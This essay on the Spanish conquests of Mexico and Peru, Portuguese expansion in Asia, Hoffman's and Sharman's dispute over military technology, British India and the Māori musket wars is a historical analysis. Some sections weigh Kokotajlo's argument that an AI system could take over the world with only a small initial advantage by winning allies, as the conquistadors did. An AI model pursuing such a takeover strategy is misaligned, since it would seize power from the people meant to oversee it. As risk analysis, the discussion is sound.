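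Historians disagree about how many people died in the 1520 epidemic. Francis Brooks called it a mild attack like those in Europe and traced the stories of catastrophe to a Franciscan friar known as Motolinía. McCaa had some sympathy for this view at first but gave it up after checking the Spanish and Nahuatl sources. Several of them do not depend on Motolinía, including a Spanish judge's report from August 1520. A conquistador later testified that more than a quarter of the indigenous population had died, including many captains and warriors, and that this shortened the war. McCaa thinks precise figures are impossible, but considers a toll of half too high and anything from a fifth to a third plausible.

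The toll was so high partly because everyone fell ill at once. In Europe smallpox was a childhood disease, and adults who had survived it could nurse the sick. In Mexico whole households had nobody to bring them water or food. McCaa illustrates the importance of nursing with an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899. Of 421 infected people who accepted nursing, 24 died. A settlement half the size refused it and lost 163 people, or about 74%.

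The historian David S. Jones warns that the common phrase "no immunity" combines several different explanations. Native Americans may have lacked protective genes or the antibodies that people acquire from childhood infections, or hunger, exhaustion and stress under colonial rule may have weakened them. To the extent that the last explanation is right, many of the deaths resulted from the conquest and so cannot have caused it.

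For Peru, even the identity of the disease is uncertain. The usual story is that smallpox spread ahead of the Spaniards and killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, setting off the civil war. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993), a British Academy paper, lists this among the well-documented cases of disease arriving before the invaders. But McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, call the evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory". That evidence comes almost entirely from brief remarks in chronicles, few of which clearly state that smallpox killed the emperor. Another candidate is bartonellosis, a sandfly-borne infection native to the Andes.

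Pizarro benefited from the disputed succession whatever the emperor Huayna Capac died of. If it was a European disease, contact with Europe helped to cause the civil war, whereas a local infection would mean that the war was simply good luck for Pizarro.

### Experience of earlier conquests

By 1519 the Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for about 25 years, and they had fought in the Canaries before that. Taking a ruler hostage was a familiar tactic to them. According to Kokotajlo, Pizarro talked to Cortés before setting out for Peru, whereas the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo counts three mistakes that the Incas would hardly have made if they had known. They let Pizarro through their mountain defences, their emperor entered the square with unarmed attendants, and they kept obeying him after his capture, although the Spaniards were clearly stalling.

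This explains Cajamarca better than any weapon does. It fits Mexico less well, because Moctezuma was well informed. He had the coast watched after the first Spanish sails appeared in 1517, and his painters recorded the numbers of men, horses and ships. His messengers followed Cortés to the capital. In Townsend's account, he let the Spaniards in because he knew how well they fought in the open. A long and bloody battle outside his capital would have shown his subjects that he was weak, and they might have revolted even if he won. But he did not know where the Spaniards came from or how many more might follow.

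The advantage of experience also fades. By 1536 Manco Inca had lived among the Spaniards for more than two years and knew their habits, horses and weapons, but he still could not retake Cuzco.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo inferred from the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque that an AI system might not need overwhelming powers to take over the world. He was responding to a view he had met among AI researchers, that whoever takes over the world must first have more power than the rest of it combined. Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period as the Spanish conquests. All three men had a tiny share of the resources in their regions, somewhat better technology, little local knowledge and quarrels in their own ranks. Kokotajlo said that he was not a historian and had relied on Wikipedia.

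Kokotajlo uses a thought experiment to argue that technology was not enough. In it, Cortés finds 500 local warriors, gives them all his equipment, trains them to use it expertly and leaves. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He concludes that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic skill that the Spaniards had learned from earlier conquests.

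The 500 warriors in the thought experiment would have lacked more than skill. They would have had no ships to bring them powder, horses and fresh men, and others might have been less willing to follow them because their city had old enemies. If they had failed, we could not tell which of these disadvantages mattered most. In the reverse experiment, 500 Spaniards with all their experience, but with cotton armour, obsidian blades and no horses, would probably have died in their first battles with Tlaxcala.

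In his June talk, Kokotajlo described conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next. This helps explain how a small force could defeat a large empire. In the discussion that followed, someone compared conquest to an epidemic, where a disease that is just infectious enough can spread through a population of any size. If that is right, the ratio of Spaniards to Aztecs mattered little compared with whether Cortés's advantage was large enough for each success to lead to another.

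### Would losing 90% of the people remove 90% of the power?

A critic of the essay argued that disease, rather than technology or cunning, had destroyed the American empires. On this view, the conquests show little about what a small force can do, because the Spaniards attacked societies that were already collapsing. The critic pointed to Africa, whose people had immunity to Old World diseases. Europeans conquered little of its interior until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Incas.

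Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque in Asia. He added that if African diseases kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there did not show that their weapons and experience were too weak. His main reply was that even if an epidemic had killed 90% of the population, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards.

An empire of five million people facing a force of 500 has 10,000 people for every invader. If nine in ten of them die and power falls in proportion, the ratio is still 1,000 to one, and the conquest is almost as surprising as before. The critic held that a society that loses 90% of its people stops working, because nobody knows who is in command and nobody brings in the harvest. A reader who summed up the argument suggested that this would destroy 99.9% or more of the society's power. The effective ratio would then be ten to one or less,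 which horses and steel might overcome.

Neither side had the right figure for the death toll. The 90% decline often quoted for Mexico took about a century, through several later epidemics and decades of forced labour. If McCaa is right, the epidemic of 1520 killed perhaps a quarter of the population. Kokotajlo later said he remembered a figure of about half, and compared the epidemic to the Black Death, which did not enable small bands of adventurers to conquer Europe's kingdoms. But Europe faced no invaders who were immune to plague, which weakens the comparison.

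Mexica and Inca political organisation did not collapse. The Mexica chose a new ruler after Cuitlahuac's death and defended their city street by street for nearly three months. Atahualpa commanded a large, disciplined army at Cajamarca, but his government was so centralised that his capture paralysed it. Manco raised another huge army four years later. The Mexica did lose authority over other cities in 1520, when those cities were choosing sides.

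Before reading Prescott, Kokotajlo thought he would probably end up giving Cortés better than a one-in-ten chance of winning without smallpox. Afterwards he put the chance definitely above one in ten and possibly above one in two, partly because he believed Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. Townsend and Brooks reject that claim, and if Cortés was only a guest during those months, he had achieved much less before the epidemic than Kokotajlo assumed. For a time Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of chaos and disruption, but he dropped this condition after reading more history. It seems worth keeping at least for Peru, where Pizarro arrived just as a civil war was ending.

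### What two conquests can show about causes

Most of the suggested causes were present in both conquests, so comparing the two cannot separate them. The conquests are also not independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés. Adding failed expeditions would help, but people seldom retell them. When a listener asked Kokotajlo for examples, he mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, led an expedition to the northern Inca lands in 1534, lost many people in the snow of the Andes, and found that other Spaniards had got there first. These men failed because they lacked food, warmth or an empire to capture, so their failures are weak evidence of how their weapons would have done against a united opponent. Hernández de Córdoba's defeat by the Maya is better evidence, although he had no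 horses.

The order of events can rule out some explanations, because a cause must come before its effect. Smallpox arrived after Tlaxcala had joined the war, so it did not bring Tlaxcala in. The shock of unfamiliar weapons cannot explain a siege that took place two years after the Mexica first saw them. The order of events cannot show how much each remaining cause contributed. Cortés would probably have lost in 1521 if he had lacked either the alliances or the ships, so it makes little sense to ask which contributed more.

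The sources also make the conquests hard to assess. Cortés wrote his letters to win a pardon and a reward. No indigenous account of the war in Mexico survives from the 1520s or 1530s, and the record for Peru is even thinner.

Even so, knowing who had the technology first predicts the result fairly well here. Someone who knew only which side had ocean-going ships, steel and horses would have picked the eventual rulers of central Mexico and the Andes. They would not have foreseen that the Mexica would drive the Spanish out of Tenochtitlan in June 1520, or that Inca rule would last in Vilcabamba until 1572.

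### What the conquered could still bargain for

Tlaxcala was on the winning side of the war but still lost its independence. Its position was strongest in July 1520, when Cortés's beaten army returned there and Mexica envoys were asking the Tlaxcalans to change sides. Tlaxcalans later testified that they had set terms for their support, including the city of Cholula, a share of the plunder and freedom from tribute. They did not get Cholula or a full exemption from tribute. In 1535, however, the Crown promised never to hand their province to a private lord, and they kept their own government under a royal official.

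The Tlaxcalans could bargain seventy years after the conquest because the Spaniards still needed them. In 1591 some 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle on the northern frontier, where Spain had failed to subdue the local peoples by force. In return they received noble status, exemption from tribute, and the right to carry arms and ride horses. These were real negotiated settlements, but they could not protect the Tlaxcalans from disease, and McCaa notes that their population collapsed too.

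Other allies did worse. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala helped Alvarado defeat their rivals, the K'iche', in 1524. He then demanded so much gold from them that they rose against him within months. One of their kings, Cahí Ymox, led a second rising between 1533 and 1535. Their case closely fits the commitment problem, because Alvarado had little reason to treat them well once he had beaten the K'iche', especially as he had brought thousands of warriors from central Mexico.

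In 1536 Manco Inca tried to reverse the conquest by force. He surrounded fewer than 200 Spaniards, along with their Andean allies, in Cuzco with an army that Spanish witnesses estimated at 100,000 or more. His commanders wiped out four columns that were marching to relieve the city. But he could not take Cuzco, and he gradually lost support, partly because his soldiers were farmers who had to go home and plant.

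Manco's revolt still won his family concessions. Vilcabamba was hard to invade and its raids were a nuisance, so the Spaniards negotiated. In 1566 Manco's son Titu Cusi signed a treaty in which he accepted the Spanish king as his overlord and let in missionaries, while keeping his territory and receiving an income. The treaty lasted six years, until a new viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, decided that he had the means to fight a war and took the killing of a Spanish envoy as a reason to start one.

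The conquered had no part in negotiating the most far-reaching terms. In 1542 Charles V issued the New Laws, which banned the enslavement of indigenous people and stopped settlers from passing on their encomiendas, grants of the tribute and labour of particular communities. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas had campaigned for the laws, and the Crown itself did not want a hereditary nobility an ocean away. But the settlers, unlike the people the laws protected, could harm the Crown if it refused their demands. In Peru they rebelled under Pizarro's brother Gonzalo. By the time they killed the viceroy, Charles had already withdrawn the ban on inheritance.

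The settlers then tried to buy their encomiendas in perpetuity. Around 1560 a group of Andean lords, with Las Casas and another friar acting for them, offered the next king, Philip II, 100,000 ducats more than any offer from the settlers if he refused to sell to them. Philip, who was short of money, considered both offers for years but never completed a sale to either side.

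## Ships and guns in Asia, and the dispute over military technology

In the decades when Spain was conquering Mexico and Peru, the Portuguese took similar weapons to Asia, where people already had steel, horses and gunpowder. The economic historian Philip Hoffman points out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that disease gave the Portuguese no advantage there, because South Asians were as used to smallpox and measles as Europeans were. The Portuguese won ports and tolls, but little land far from the coast. Historians still argue over how much better weapons contributed even to these gains.

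### Ports, tolls and paid passes

Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498. Merchants there were used to paying customs duties in port, but no state had tried to control shipping across the whole Indian Ocean until Portugal, a kingdom of little more than a million people, did. Portuguese ships had hulls strong enough to carry heavy guns and withstand their recoil, while most of the merchant ships they met had few guns or none.

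In February 1509, off the port of Diu in north-western India, the Portuguese viceroy Francisco de Almeida destroyed a fleet that the Mamluk sultan of Egypt had sent against him, along with ships from Gujarat and Calicut. The Mamluks never got another fleet to India before the Ottomans conquered them in 1517.

Almeida's successor, Afonso de Albuquerque, set out to capture the ports that controlled the main sea routes. He took Goa in 1510, lost it to the sultan of Bijapur within months, and retook it that November with more ships. In 1511 he captured Malacca, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the China seas, although the defenders outnumbered his men by nearly twenty to one. His troops drove off war elephants with their pikes, then built a European-style fortress. Hoffman notes that the fortress held out in 1568 against a force ten times the size of the garrison and its allies. Albuquerque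 failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never closed the Red Sea. In 1515 he took control of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, and left its king on the throne as a vassal.

The Portuguese made money from these ports by requiring merchant ships to carry passes called *cartazes*. Each pass named the ship and its destination and listed goods the captain could not carry, such as pepper. He also had to call at a Portuguese port and pay duty there. The passes were cheap, and most of the income came from the duties. Portuguese patrols could seize any ship without a pass, so merchants were in effect paying the Portuguese not to attack them. Even Akbar, the Mughal emperor who ruled most of northern India, had his ships carry passes when they took pilgrims to the Red Sea.

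For these merchants, the arrival of armed European ships decided who would collect the tolls. The Portuguese still could not charge whatever they liked, because ships could slip past the patrols or use other ports. Many Muslim merchants left Malacca for Aceh and Johor. By the 1560s about as much pepper was reaching Europe through the Red Sea as around the Cape of Good Hope.

### Where the Portuguese had to bargain

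Pepper grew inland, beyond the reach of naval guns. The Portuguese bought much of it at Cochin, in southern India. Its ruler let them build a fort in 1503 because he wanted help against Calicut, his stronger neighbour.

The Portuguese had to bargain at Diu too, despite their victory there. Their large fleet tried to take the town in 1531 and failed. They got a fort only in 1535, after Humayun, Akbar's father, had overrun much of Gujarat and its sultan needed an ally. Once inside, they were hard to remove. An Ottoman fleet and a Gujarati army besieged the fort together in 1538 and gave up.

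China was able to keep the Portuguese out. In 1521 a Ming fleet drove them from an anchorage near modern Hong Kong, and in 1522 another Ming fleet beat a second Portuguese squadron and captured two of its ships. The Ming commanders were fighting close to home with many more vessels, and Chinese craftsmen were soon copying the captured guns. The Portuguese came back as smugglers. In about 1557 local officials let them live at Macau, where they paid rent and customs duties and remained under Chinese authority. This arrangement was a true settlement because both sides had bargaining power. China could have starved the town by closing the road to it, while the Portuguese brought in Japanese silver that Chinese merchants wanted and could not legally fetch.

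The Portuguese kept their lead at sea much longer than their lead in guns. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman 2011) repeats an estimate that about 2,000 Portuguese renegades and mercenaries were in India in 1565. Many such men sold their knowledge of European weapons and tactics. A ruler could hire a gunner in a week, but building an ocean-going fleet required shipyards, timber, trained crews and many years of spending.

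Oman eventually built a navy. Its forces took Muscat from the Portuguese in 1650, then used captured and purchased ships to raid Portuguese ports in India. In 1698 they took Mombasa, which had European-style fortifications, as the Asian Review of Books notes in its review of *Empires of the Weak*. By then other Europeans had also brought armed ships to Asia and were willing to use them against Portugal. English ships, for example, had helped the shah of Persia take Hormuz in 1622.

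These cases fit what bargaining theory suggested. The Portuguese dictated terms to merchants who had no navy to protect them. They negotiated with rulers who controlled the goods they wanted or could cut off their food, and they lost ground once their opponents had ships or an ally with ships.

### The military revolution

Many historians have traced Europe's success overseas to a "military revolution" in its wars at home. Age of Revolutions (2026) dates the debate over this idea to Michael Roberts's work in the 1950s. As Kinkel (2019) summarizes the argument in a review of *Empires of the Weak*, guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to raise larger and better-trained armies, which needed larger bureaucracies. Low, thick walls could withstand cannon fire, so sieges took longer and needed more men. Infantry learned to fire in volleys, one row shooting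 while the others reloaded, which took a great deal of drill. Geoffrey Parker later argued that this way of fighting helped Europeans conquer other continents.

The idea of a military revolution has critics even as an account of Europe. Jeremy Black, in *European Warfare 1494-1660 and the Military Revolution*, finds it useful for analysis but warns that it can distract historians from new work on places such as the British Isles and Eastern Europe.

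It is also unclear why Europeans ended up with the best guns. Gunpowder weapons came from China, and Hoffman dates volley fire there to the late fourteenth century, two hundred years before Europeans used it. The Japanese may have discovered it in the 1570s. Yet by the late seventeenth century China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had all fallen behind. Competition among Europe's many states, a common explanation for its lead over a unified China, does not fully account for this. Eighteenth-century India also had many competing states, constant war and a busy arms market, but most of the new weapons and tactics there still came from Europe.

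Hoffman wants to explain how Europeans came to control 84% of the world's land by 1914. The historian D. K. Fieldhouse had published that figure without a source, so Hoffman recalculated it and got between 83.0% and 84.4%. The figure includes Europe, the Russian Empire and former colonies such as the United States. For 1800, when industrialisation had barely begun in Britain and had not begun elsewhere, the usual figure is 35%. Hoffman's recalculations for that year ranged from 36% to 51%, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Siberia he counted as under their control, but he kept the published 35%.

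If we leave out Europe, which makes up about 8% of the world's land, these figures imply that Europeans took between two-fifths and two-thirds of their territory after 1800, when they increasingly had steamers and, later, machine guns. Land area is also a poor measure of power over people, since it gives Siberia far more weight than Bengal, and it leaves out the pressure Europeans put on states they did not rule. Peter Turchin, in a blog post also called *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, observes that China and the Ottoman Empire were among the 16% that Europeans never colonised, but were not truly independent in 1914 either.

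### Hoffman's tournament model

In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman (2012) treats war between European kings as a tournament, in which rivals spend heavily for a prize that only one can win. Two rulers each decide whether to compete for a prize worth P, such as territory, a trade monopoly, glory or victory over an enemy of the faith. To compete, a ruler must pay a fixed cost, b, to set up an army or navy and a tax system. He then chooses how much to spend on fighting (z₁ for ruler 1 and z₂ for ruler 2).

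Raising money and men also has a political price, because taxpayers may revolt and nobles may resist. The political cost of each unit of spending is c₁ for ruler 1 and c₂ for ruler 2, and ruler 2 is the one for whom it is higher, if they differ. The chance of winning depends on each side's share of total spending, so ruler 1 can expect to gain

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

The first part is the value of the prize multiplied by his chance of winning it. The rest is what he pays whether he wins or loses. Ruler 2 faces the same calculation with his own costs. If each chooses the spending that is best for him given what the other spends, both will go to war only if

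P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

War is therefore likely when the prize is valuable, armies are cheap to set up, and the two rulers find it about equally hard to raise money. If ruler 2 finds it much harder, he stays out and ruler 1 takes the prize unopposed. When they do fight, their total spending, Z, is

Z = P/(c₁ + c₂)

and ruler 1 wins with a probability of 1 − c₁/(c₁ + c₂). The following examples apply these formulas to a prize worth 100 and a fixed cost of 10.

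| Political cost per unit (ruler 1, ruler 2) | Smallest prize that leads to war | Result | Total spending |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 and 1 | 40 | War | 50 |
| 1 and 2 | 90 | War | 33 |
| 1 and 3 | 160 | Peace, because ruler 2 stays out | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 40 | War | 10 |

The rulers in the first and last rows are equally likely to fight, but those in the last row spend only a fifth as much. Hoffman's explanation differs from the simpler one based on competition because, in his, states can fight constantly without spending much on war.

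Spending matters in the model because rulers learn from fighting, even if nobody sets out to invent anything. Each unit of spending is like one try at finding an improvement. The improvement's size is random, but it cannot exceed a limit, a, set by what people know at the time. If F(x) is the chance that one try yields an improvement no larger than x, the chance that none of Z tries yields a larger one is F(x) raised to the power Z. That chance shrinks as Z grows, so heavy spending makes a large improvement more likely.

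A new technology improves faster than an old one because its users are further from the limit. Suppose each try is equally likely to land anywhere between zero and the limit. The best of nine tries would average 90% of the limit, and reaching 99% would take another ninety tries. Mounted archery was more than two thousand years old by 1500 and had little room left to improve, but gunpowder weapons had plenty. Progress need not slow down if science raises the limit, though Hoffman thinks science rarely did so before the eighteenth century.

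He also assumes that after each reign both sides copy the best improvement. Copying kept the European rivals at similar levels of military technology while all of them pulled ahead of rulers outside the contest. For the peoples those rivals later attacked, the intensity of the competition in Europe mattered more than which rival was ahead.

### Four conditions

According to Hoffman, a region would keep improving gunpowder weapons only if its rulers fought often, spent heavily, relied mainly on gunpowder, and could get the latest improvements cheaply. He argues that only western Europe met all four conditions throughout 1500–1800.

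| Region | Condition it failed | Hoffman's explanation |
|--|--|--|
| China | Reliance on gunpowder | The main enemies were mounted nomads, who had no cities to besiege and moved too fast for artillery |
| Japan after 1603 | Frequent war | The Tokugawa shoguns had unified the country, and fighting abroad required an expensive navy |
| India in the 1700s | Heavy spending | Local elites kept much of the revenue, and family quarrels over succession made victory less valuable |
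| Ottoman Empire | Reliance on gunpowder, and later heavy spending | It needed cavalry and galleys as well as guns, and by the 1700s it collected less tax than its rivals |
| Russia before the late 1600s | Reliance on gunpowder | Its main enemy on land was the nomadic Tatars |

The fourth condition, easy access to improvements, required more than the ability to buy weapons. In the eighteenth century French foundries began casting cannon as solid pieces and boring them out, which made the guns more accurate. When Spain wanted the method, the Swiss founder who had perfected it had to bring a whole team of skilled workers, and he was allowed to impose heavy penalties on any who quit. Getting such a team to move to India or China would have been much harder.

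For the model to work, Hoffman must also explain why kings kept choosing war when, as bargaining theory shows, a deal could have spared both sides the losses. He argues that kings got most of the benefit of victory while their subjects bore most of the burden, and that glory cannot be divided or even won without a fight. Kings also risked little. Outside civil wars, no major western European monarch lost his throne after a military defeat between 1498 and 1789.

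### Wars, taxes and the price of guns

Hoffman's figures on how often countries fought support his claim that fighting alone does not produce better guns. Between 1500 and 1799, China was fighting foreign enemies 56% of the time, slightly more than France (52%) or England (53%), though less than Spain (81%). Without wars against nomads, China's share falls to 3%. In Europe, war became less common as weapons improved. The main powers were at war an average of 71% of the time between 1550 and 1600, and 29% between 1750 and 1800.

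European governments collected far more tax per person than China's did. In 1578 the central government took about 10 grams of silver per person in England and 17 in France, but at most about 4 in China. By 1776 it took 180 grams in England, 61 in France and about 7 in China. Most of the European money went on war, while Louis XIV's palace at Versailles cost less than 2% of his tax revenue. In the 1780s military spending, including debts from earlier wars, took about 7% of national income in France and 12% in Britain, compared with about 5% in the United States at the end of the Cold War.

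These numbers show that European states could raise more money, but they are weaker evidence for the model's explanation of why. Because the political cost of raising taxes can't be observed directly, Hoffman infers it partly from tax revenue. He then uses it to explain why some rulers spent so little, which is close to circular. He does cite separate signs of high political costs, such as the threat of revolt in China, but he also accepts that low taxes there could reflect a less valuable prize for winning wars.

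Hoffman tested whether weapon makers were becoming more productive by comparing the price of guns with the cost of the labour, metal and wood that went into them. If guns get cheaper and these inputs don't, the makers must be producing more from the same labour and materials. On this measure, productivity grew by about 0.6% a year in French artillery between 1463 and 1785, and by 0.8% a year in English pistols between 1556 and 1706. In most of the pre-industrial economy, productivity growth rarely exceeded 0.1% a year for long. The rate for French muskets was also only 0.1%, but that figure doesn't account for improvements in quality.

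Those improvements raised the number of successful shots per infantryman tenfold, from 0.2 a minute to 2. Around 1600 a French musketeer could fire about once a minute, and half of his shots misfired. Only about 40% of the infantry had guns, and the rest carried pikes to protect the musketeers. By 1750 bayonets had replaced the pikes, and every infantryman had a flintlock that he could fire three times a minute, with a third of the shots misfiring.

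Comparisons with Asia are much less reliable. Hoffman found that a musket cost three to nine times as much in China as in France or England, relative to the price of food. But he had only two Chinese prices, from 1619 and 1630, both estimated by one official who wanted the army to adopt Western arms. The 1630 price may be for an unusually expensive gun, and the 1619 musket cost only about twice as much as an English one in silver. Hoffman doubts these prices can support firm conclusions, and he relies more on the direction of trade. European guns and gunners went to Asia, and hardly any came the other way.

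The price series also come from England, France and Germany, although Portugal built the first European empire in Asia. They leave out most of naval warfare, where Hoffman thinks Europe's lead was probably greatest. His one naval estimate covers the English fleet between 1588 and 1680, when firepower for a given amount of ship and crew grew by 0.4% a year, or about 44% in total. But the estimate starts almost eighty years after Albuquerque took Malacca.

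### Sharman's case against the military revolution

J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues that military innovation mattered little to European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. In *Myths of military revolution* and his later book *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he points out that European expeditions overseas lacked the defining features of the military revolution in Europe. Massed musketeers protected by pikemen hardly ever fought outside Europe. Europeans overseas relied on tiny forces, many of them private, so large drilled armies are unlikely to explain their victories there.

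Europeans also fared badly where they did send large armies. The Asian Review of Books cites Sharman's example of North Africa, where Portugal and the Habsburgs spent enormous numbers of men and sums of money for little return. In 1578 King Sebastian of Portugal took a large army to Morocco, where he and much of the army died.

Sharman's own explanation is that Europeans found local allies and, above all, deferred to rulers who were stronger than they were. In 1690, for example, the English East India Company, having lost a war against the Mughal Empire, had to pay an indemnity and beg the emperor's pardon before it could trade again. Japan expelled the Portuguese in 1639. When Macau sent an embassy the next year to ask for trade to resume, the Japanese executed most of its members, and Portugal did not retaliate. According to HistoryNet, only the greatest European commanders, with a full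 army, would have stood a chance in the battles that decided who ruled Japan around 1600.

According to a summary of Sharman's book reprinted in Arab News's *What We Are Reading Today*, Europeans gained maritime supremacy "by default" because the major local states were largely indifferent to war and trade at sea. That fits the Mughals, who lived off taxes on farmland and never built an ocean-going navy, but it fits other states less well. Egypt sent a fleet to India to fight the Portuguese, the Ottomans sent another in 1538, and Aceh attacked Malacca repeatedly. All three states cared about the sea but could not drive the Portuguese from it.

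Sharman also warns against treating European victories from Cortés to the nineteenth century as one long period of dominance. Anyone who does so is likely to credit the Portuguese of 1510 with advantages that the British had only in 1850. He treats the Americas as an exception because of disease. A review in the Asian Review of Books largely accepts his argument but says the Philippines don't quite fit his account of Asia, because Spain gained deeper control there than other Europeans did elsewhere in the region at the time.

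### Ships, forts and allies

Hoffman published before Sharman, but he had already addressed the absence of large armies. He agrees that Europeans did not send them abroad before the nineteenth century, but thinks that gunpowder let them do without. Armed ships could attack trade thousands of kilometres from home, and a small garrison in a fortress could protect their supplies, which mattered because so many soldiers died on the voyage out. Small private forces also fit his account. The Montreal Review's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World* explains that, in Hoffman's view, Europeans turned their military lead into conquest mainly through well-funded, heavily armed private ventures.

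This answer works well for Malacca and Diu, where small garrisons survived sieges by much larger forces. But a fort was only safe if ships could relieve it. In 1662 the Dutch surrendered their main fortress on Taiwan to the Chinese commander Koxinga after a siege of about nine months, even though a relief fleet had reached them. Like the fall of Muscat and Mombasa, this suggests that a determined regional power with its own ships could overcome the combination of ships and forts.

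Sharman and Hoffman also interpret local alliances differently. For Sharman, the need for allies shows how weak Europeans were. Hoffman, replying to earlier historians who argued something similar, says that people chose to join the Europeans because European weapons made them look like winners. All early modern states had internal divisions, he says, but a small foreign force could exploit them only if it had something to offer. Hoffman's explanation fits some alliances better than others. The ruler of Cochin probably valued Portuguese guns. But a desperate ruler may also welcome a small ally because it seems too weak to become his master, as the sultan of Gujarat may have done in 1535.

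Part of the disagreement is about what counts as technology. Hoffman's "gunpowder technology" includes guns, ships and forts, but also swords, pikes, drill, supply and administration, because he wants it to cover everything that made victory more likely. Sharman thinks organisation, planning and discipline were at least as important as superior weapons. Hoffman could accept most of that and still say technology decided the outcome. His broad definition makes sense for studying why armies improved, but it makes the claim that technology won wars hard to disprove. A narrower definition that leaves out anything both sides already had works better for deciding whether a technology's arrival settled a contest.

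Hoffman's statistics cannot settle how much weapons mattered overseas, because they measure what happened inside Europe. They are strong evidence that European guns became cheaper and deadlier over several centuries and that European states raised far more money for them. Someone could accept all of this and still agree with Sharman that it made little difference at Goa.

Hoffman has more direct evidence from the war records of two empires on Europe's edge. The Ottomans lost 30% of their 23 wars between 1500 and 1699, and 56% of their nine wars in the following century. Russia, which had imported Western officers and shipbuilders and could conscript serfs cheaply, went from losing 36% of 11 wars to losing 12% of 17. Both changes are in the direction the model predicts, but there were so few wars that either could be luck. Testing the claim for Asia would require a list of battles and sieges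 between Europeans and Asians, including European defeats, with the weapons, ships and allies on each side.

### British India

The conquest of India is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that European military advantages were unimportant before industrialisation. In 1757 the East India Company, which had begged the Mughal emperor's pardon less than seventy years earlier, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Bribery, loans from Indian bankers and its own artillery all helped it win. It then took over the tax revenue of one of the richest regions in the world, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India.

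In Hoffman's model, the Company won because it could raise resources at a lower political cost. Hoffman says landowning elites in the Ganges plain accepted higher taxes in return for a market in land, and that the Company could also draw on its own financial system. It used this money to hire away its enemies' best officers and their troops. Most of the soldiers who conquered India for the Company were Indians.

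No one could have predicted this result from weapons alone. Haidar Ali and his son Tipu Sultan, who ruled Mysore in southern India, had good artillery, French officers and iron-cased rockets better than any in Europe. They destroyed a Company force in 1780. But they could not match the Company's income, and their attempts to build a navy never threatened its control of the sea. Sharman argues that non-European states often made themselves easier to conquer by copying European armies, while those that fought irregular wars caused more trouble. Mysore partly supports him, since a state that depends on expensive drilled infantry is in danger when its enemy can spend more. But that danger existed only because the Company had so much money, which was a European advantage, or at least one that Europeans had seized in Bengal.

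How states borrowed may have mattered as much as how much they taxed. Jari Eloranta (2016), reviewing *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, calls the book a classic but thinks it plays down the difference between funding war with taxes and with loans. He considers cheap borrowing from merchants at home, which the Dutch and British pioneered, a huge advantage by the end of the eighteenth century. Such borrowing was also harder to copy than guns were. Tipu could buy muskets and hire Frenchmen to drill his men, but to borrow in this way, he needed lenders who believed his government would survive to repay them.

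In 1792 the Company, allied with the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad, forced Tipu to sign a treaty. He gave up about half his territory, paid a large indemnity and handed over two of his sons as hostages. He kept his kingdom but had much less money to defend it. In 1799 the Company attacked again and killed him. It then defeated the Marathas, who had helped to weaken Mysore and had taken a share of its land, and by 1818 it had taken most of their territory as well.

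## Comparisons of peoples who faced the same weapons

Mysore lost despite its good guns, so other things mattered too, and comparing peoples who faced similar weapons helps show what they were. If one people kept its land and another lost everything to the same guns, the guns cannot explain the difference. But the two peoples will have differed in several ways, so even a close comparison seldom isolates a single cause.

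### Ngāpuhi and the tribes to the south

Ngāpuhi, a Māori people of the far north of New Zealand, held the Bay of Islands, the harbour that most European ships used. Hepburn-Roper (2022), in *Firearms on the fringe of empire*, finds that this gave them a near-monopoly on the musket trade. Yet they lost the first battle in which they used muskets, in 1807 or 1808. According to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*, their neighbours Ngāti Whātua ambushed them with hand weapons, exploiting the time Ngāpuhi needed to reload. Hongi Hika, who survived the battle and later led Ngāpuhi, became convinced that muskets would work if he had enough of them.

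For a few years, he did not need many muskets. Bentley (1997), in *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*, counts only 35 among the 800 men of one Ngāpuhi war party in 1818. That party and another that year reputedly brought home about 2,000 captives. A warrior on an 1819 raid to Cook Strait said his party had four guns. When the defenders of a fort climbed its towers to throw stones, three marksmen shot them down, and the others thought a god had come with the attackers. The historian Paul D'Arcy, quoted in RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, says that fear of firearms in the Pacific soon gave way to a keen awareness of what they could do.

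The fighting at Tāmaki, where Auckland now stands, was much harder. By 1821 Ngāpuhi had between 1,000 and 2,000 muskets, including 300 that Hongi bought in Sydney on his way home from England. He brought about 1,000 guns against Ngāti Pāoa, who had 100. Ngāti Pāoa charged and forced his men back. He won only after regrouping them in a traditional wedge formation, from which they stepped out to fire, then withdrew. He used the same tactic two years later at Rotorua against Te Arawa, who reputedly had a single musket. Bentley stresses how bad the guns were. The British army's standard musket was accurate to about 75 metres and misfired about three times in ten, and the cheap muskets that traders sold to Māori were worse.

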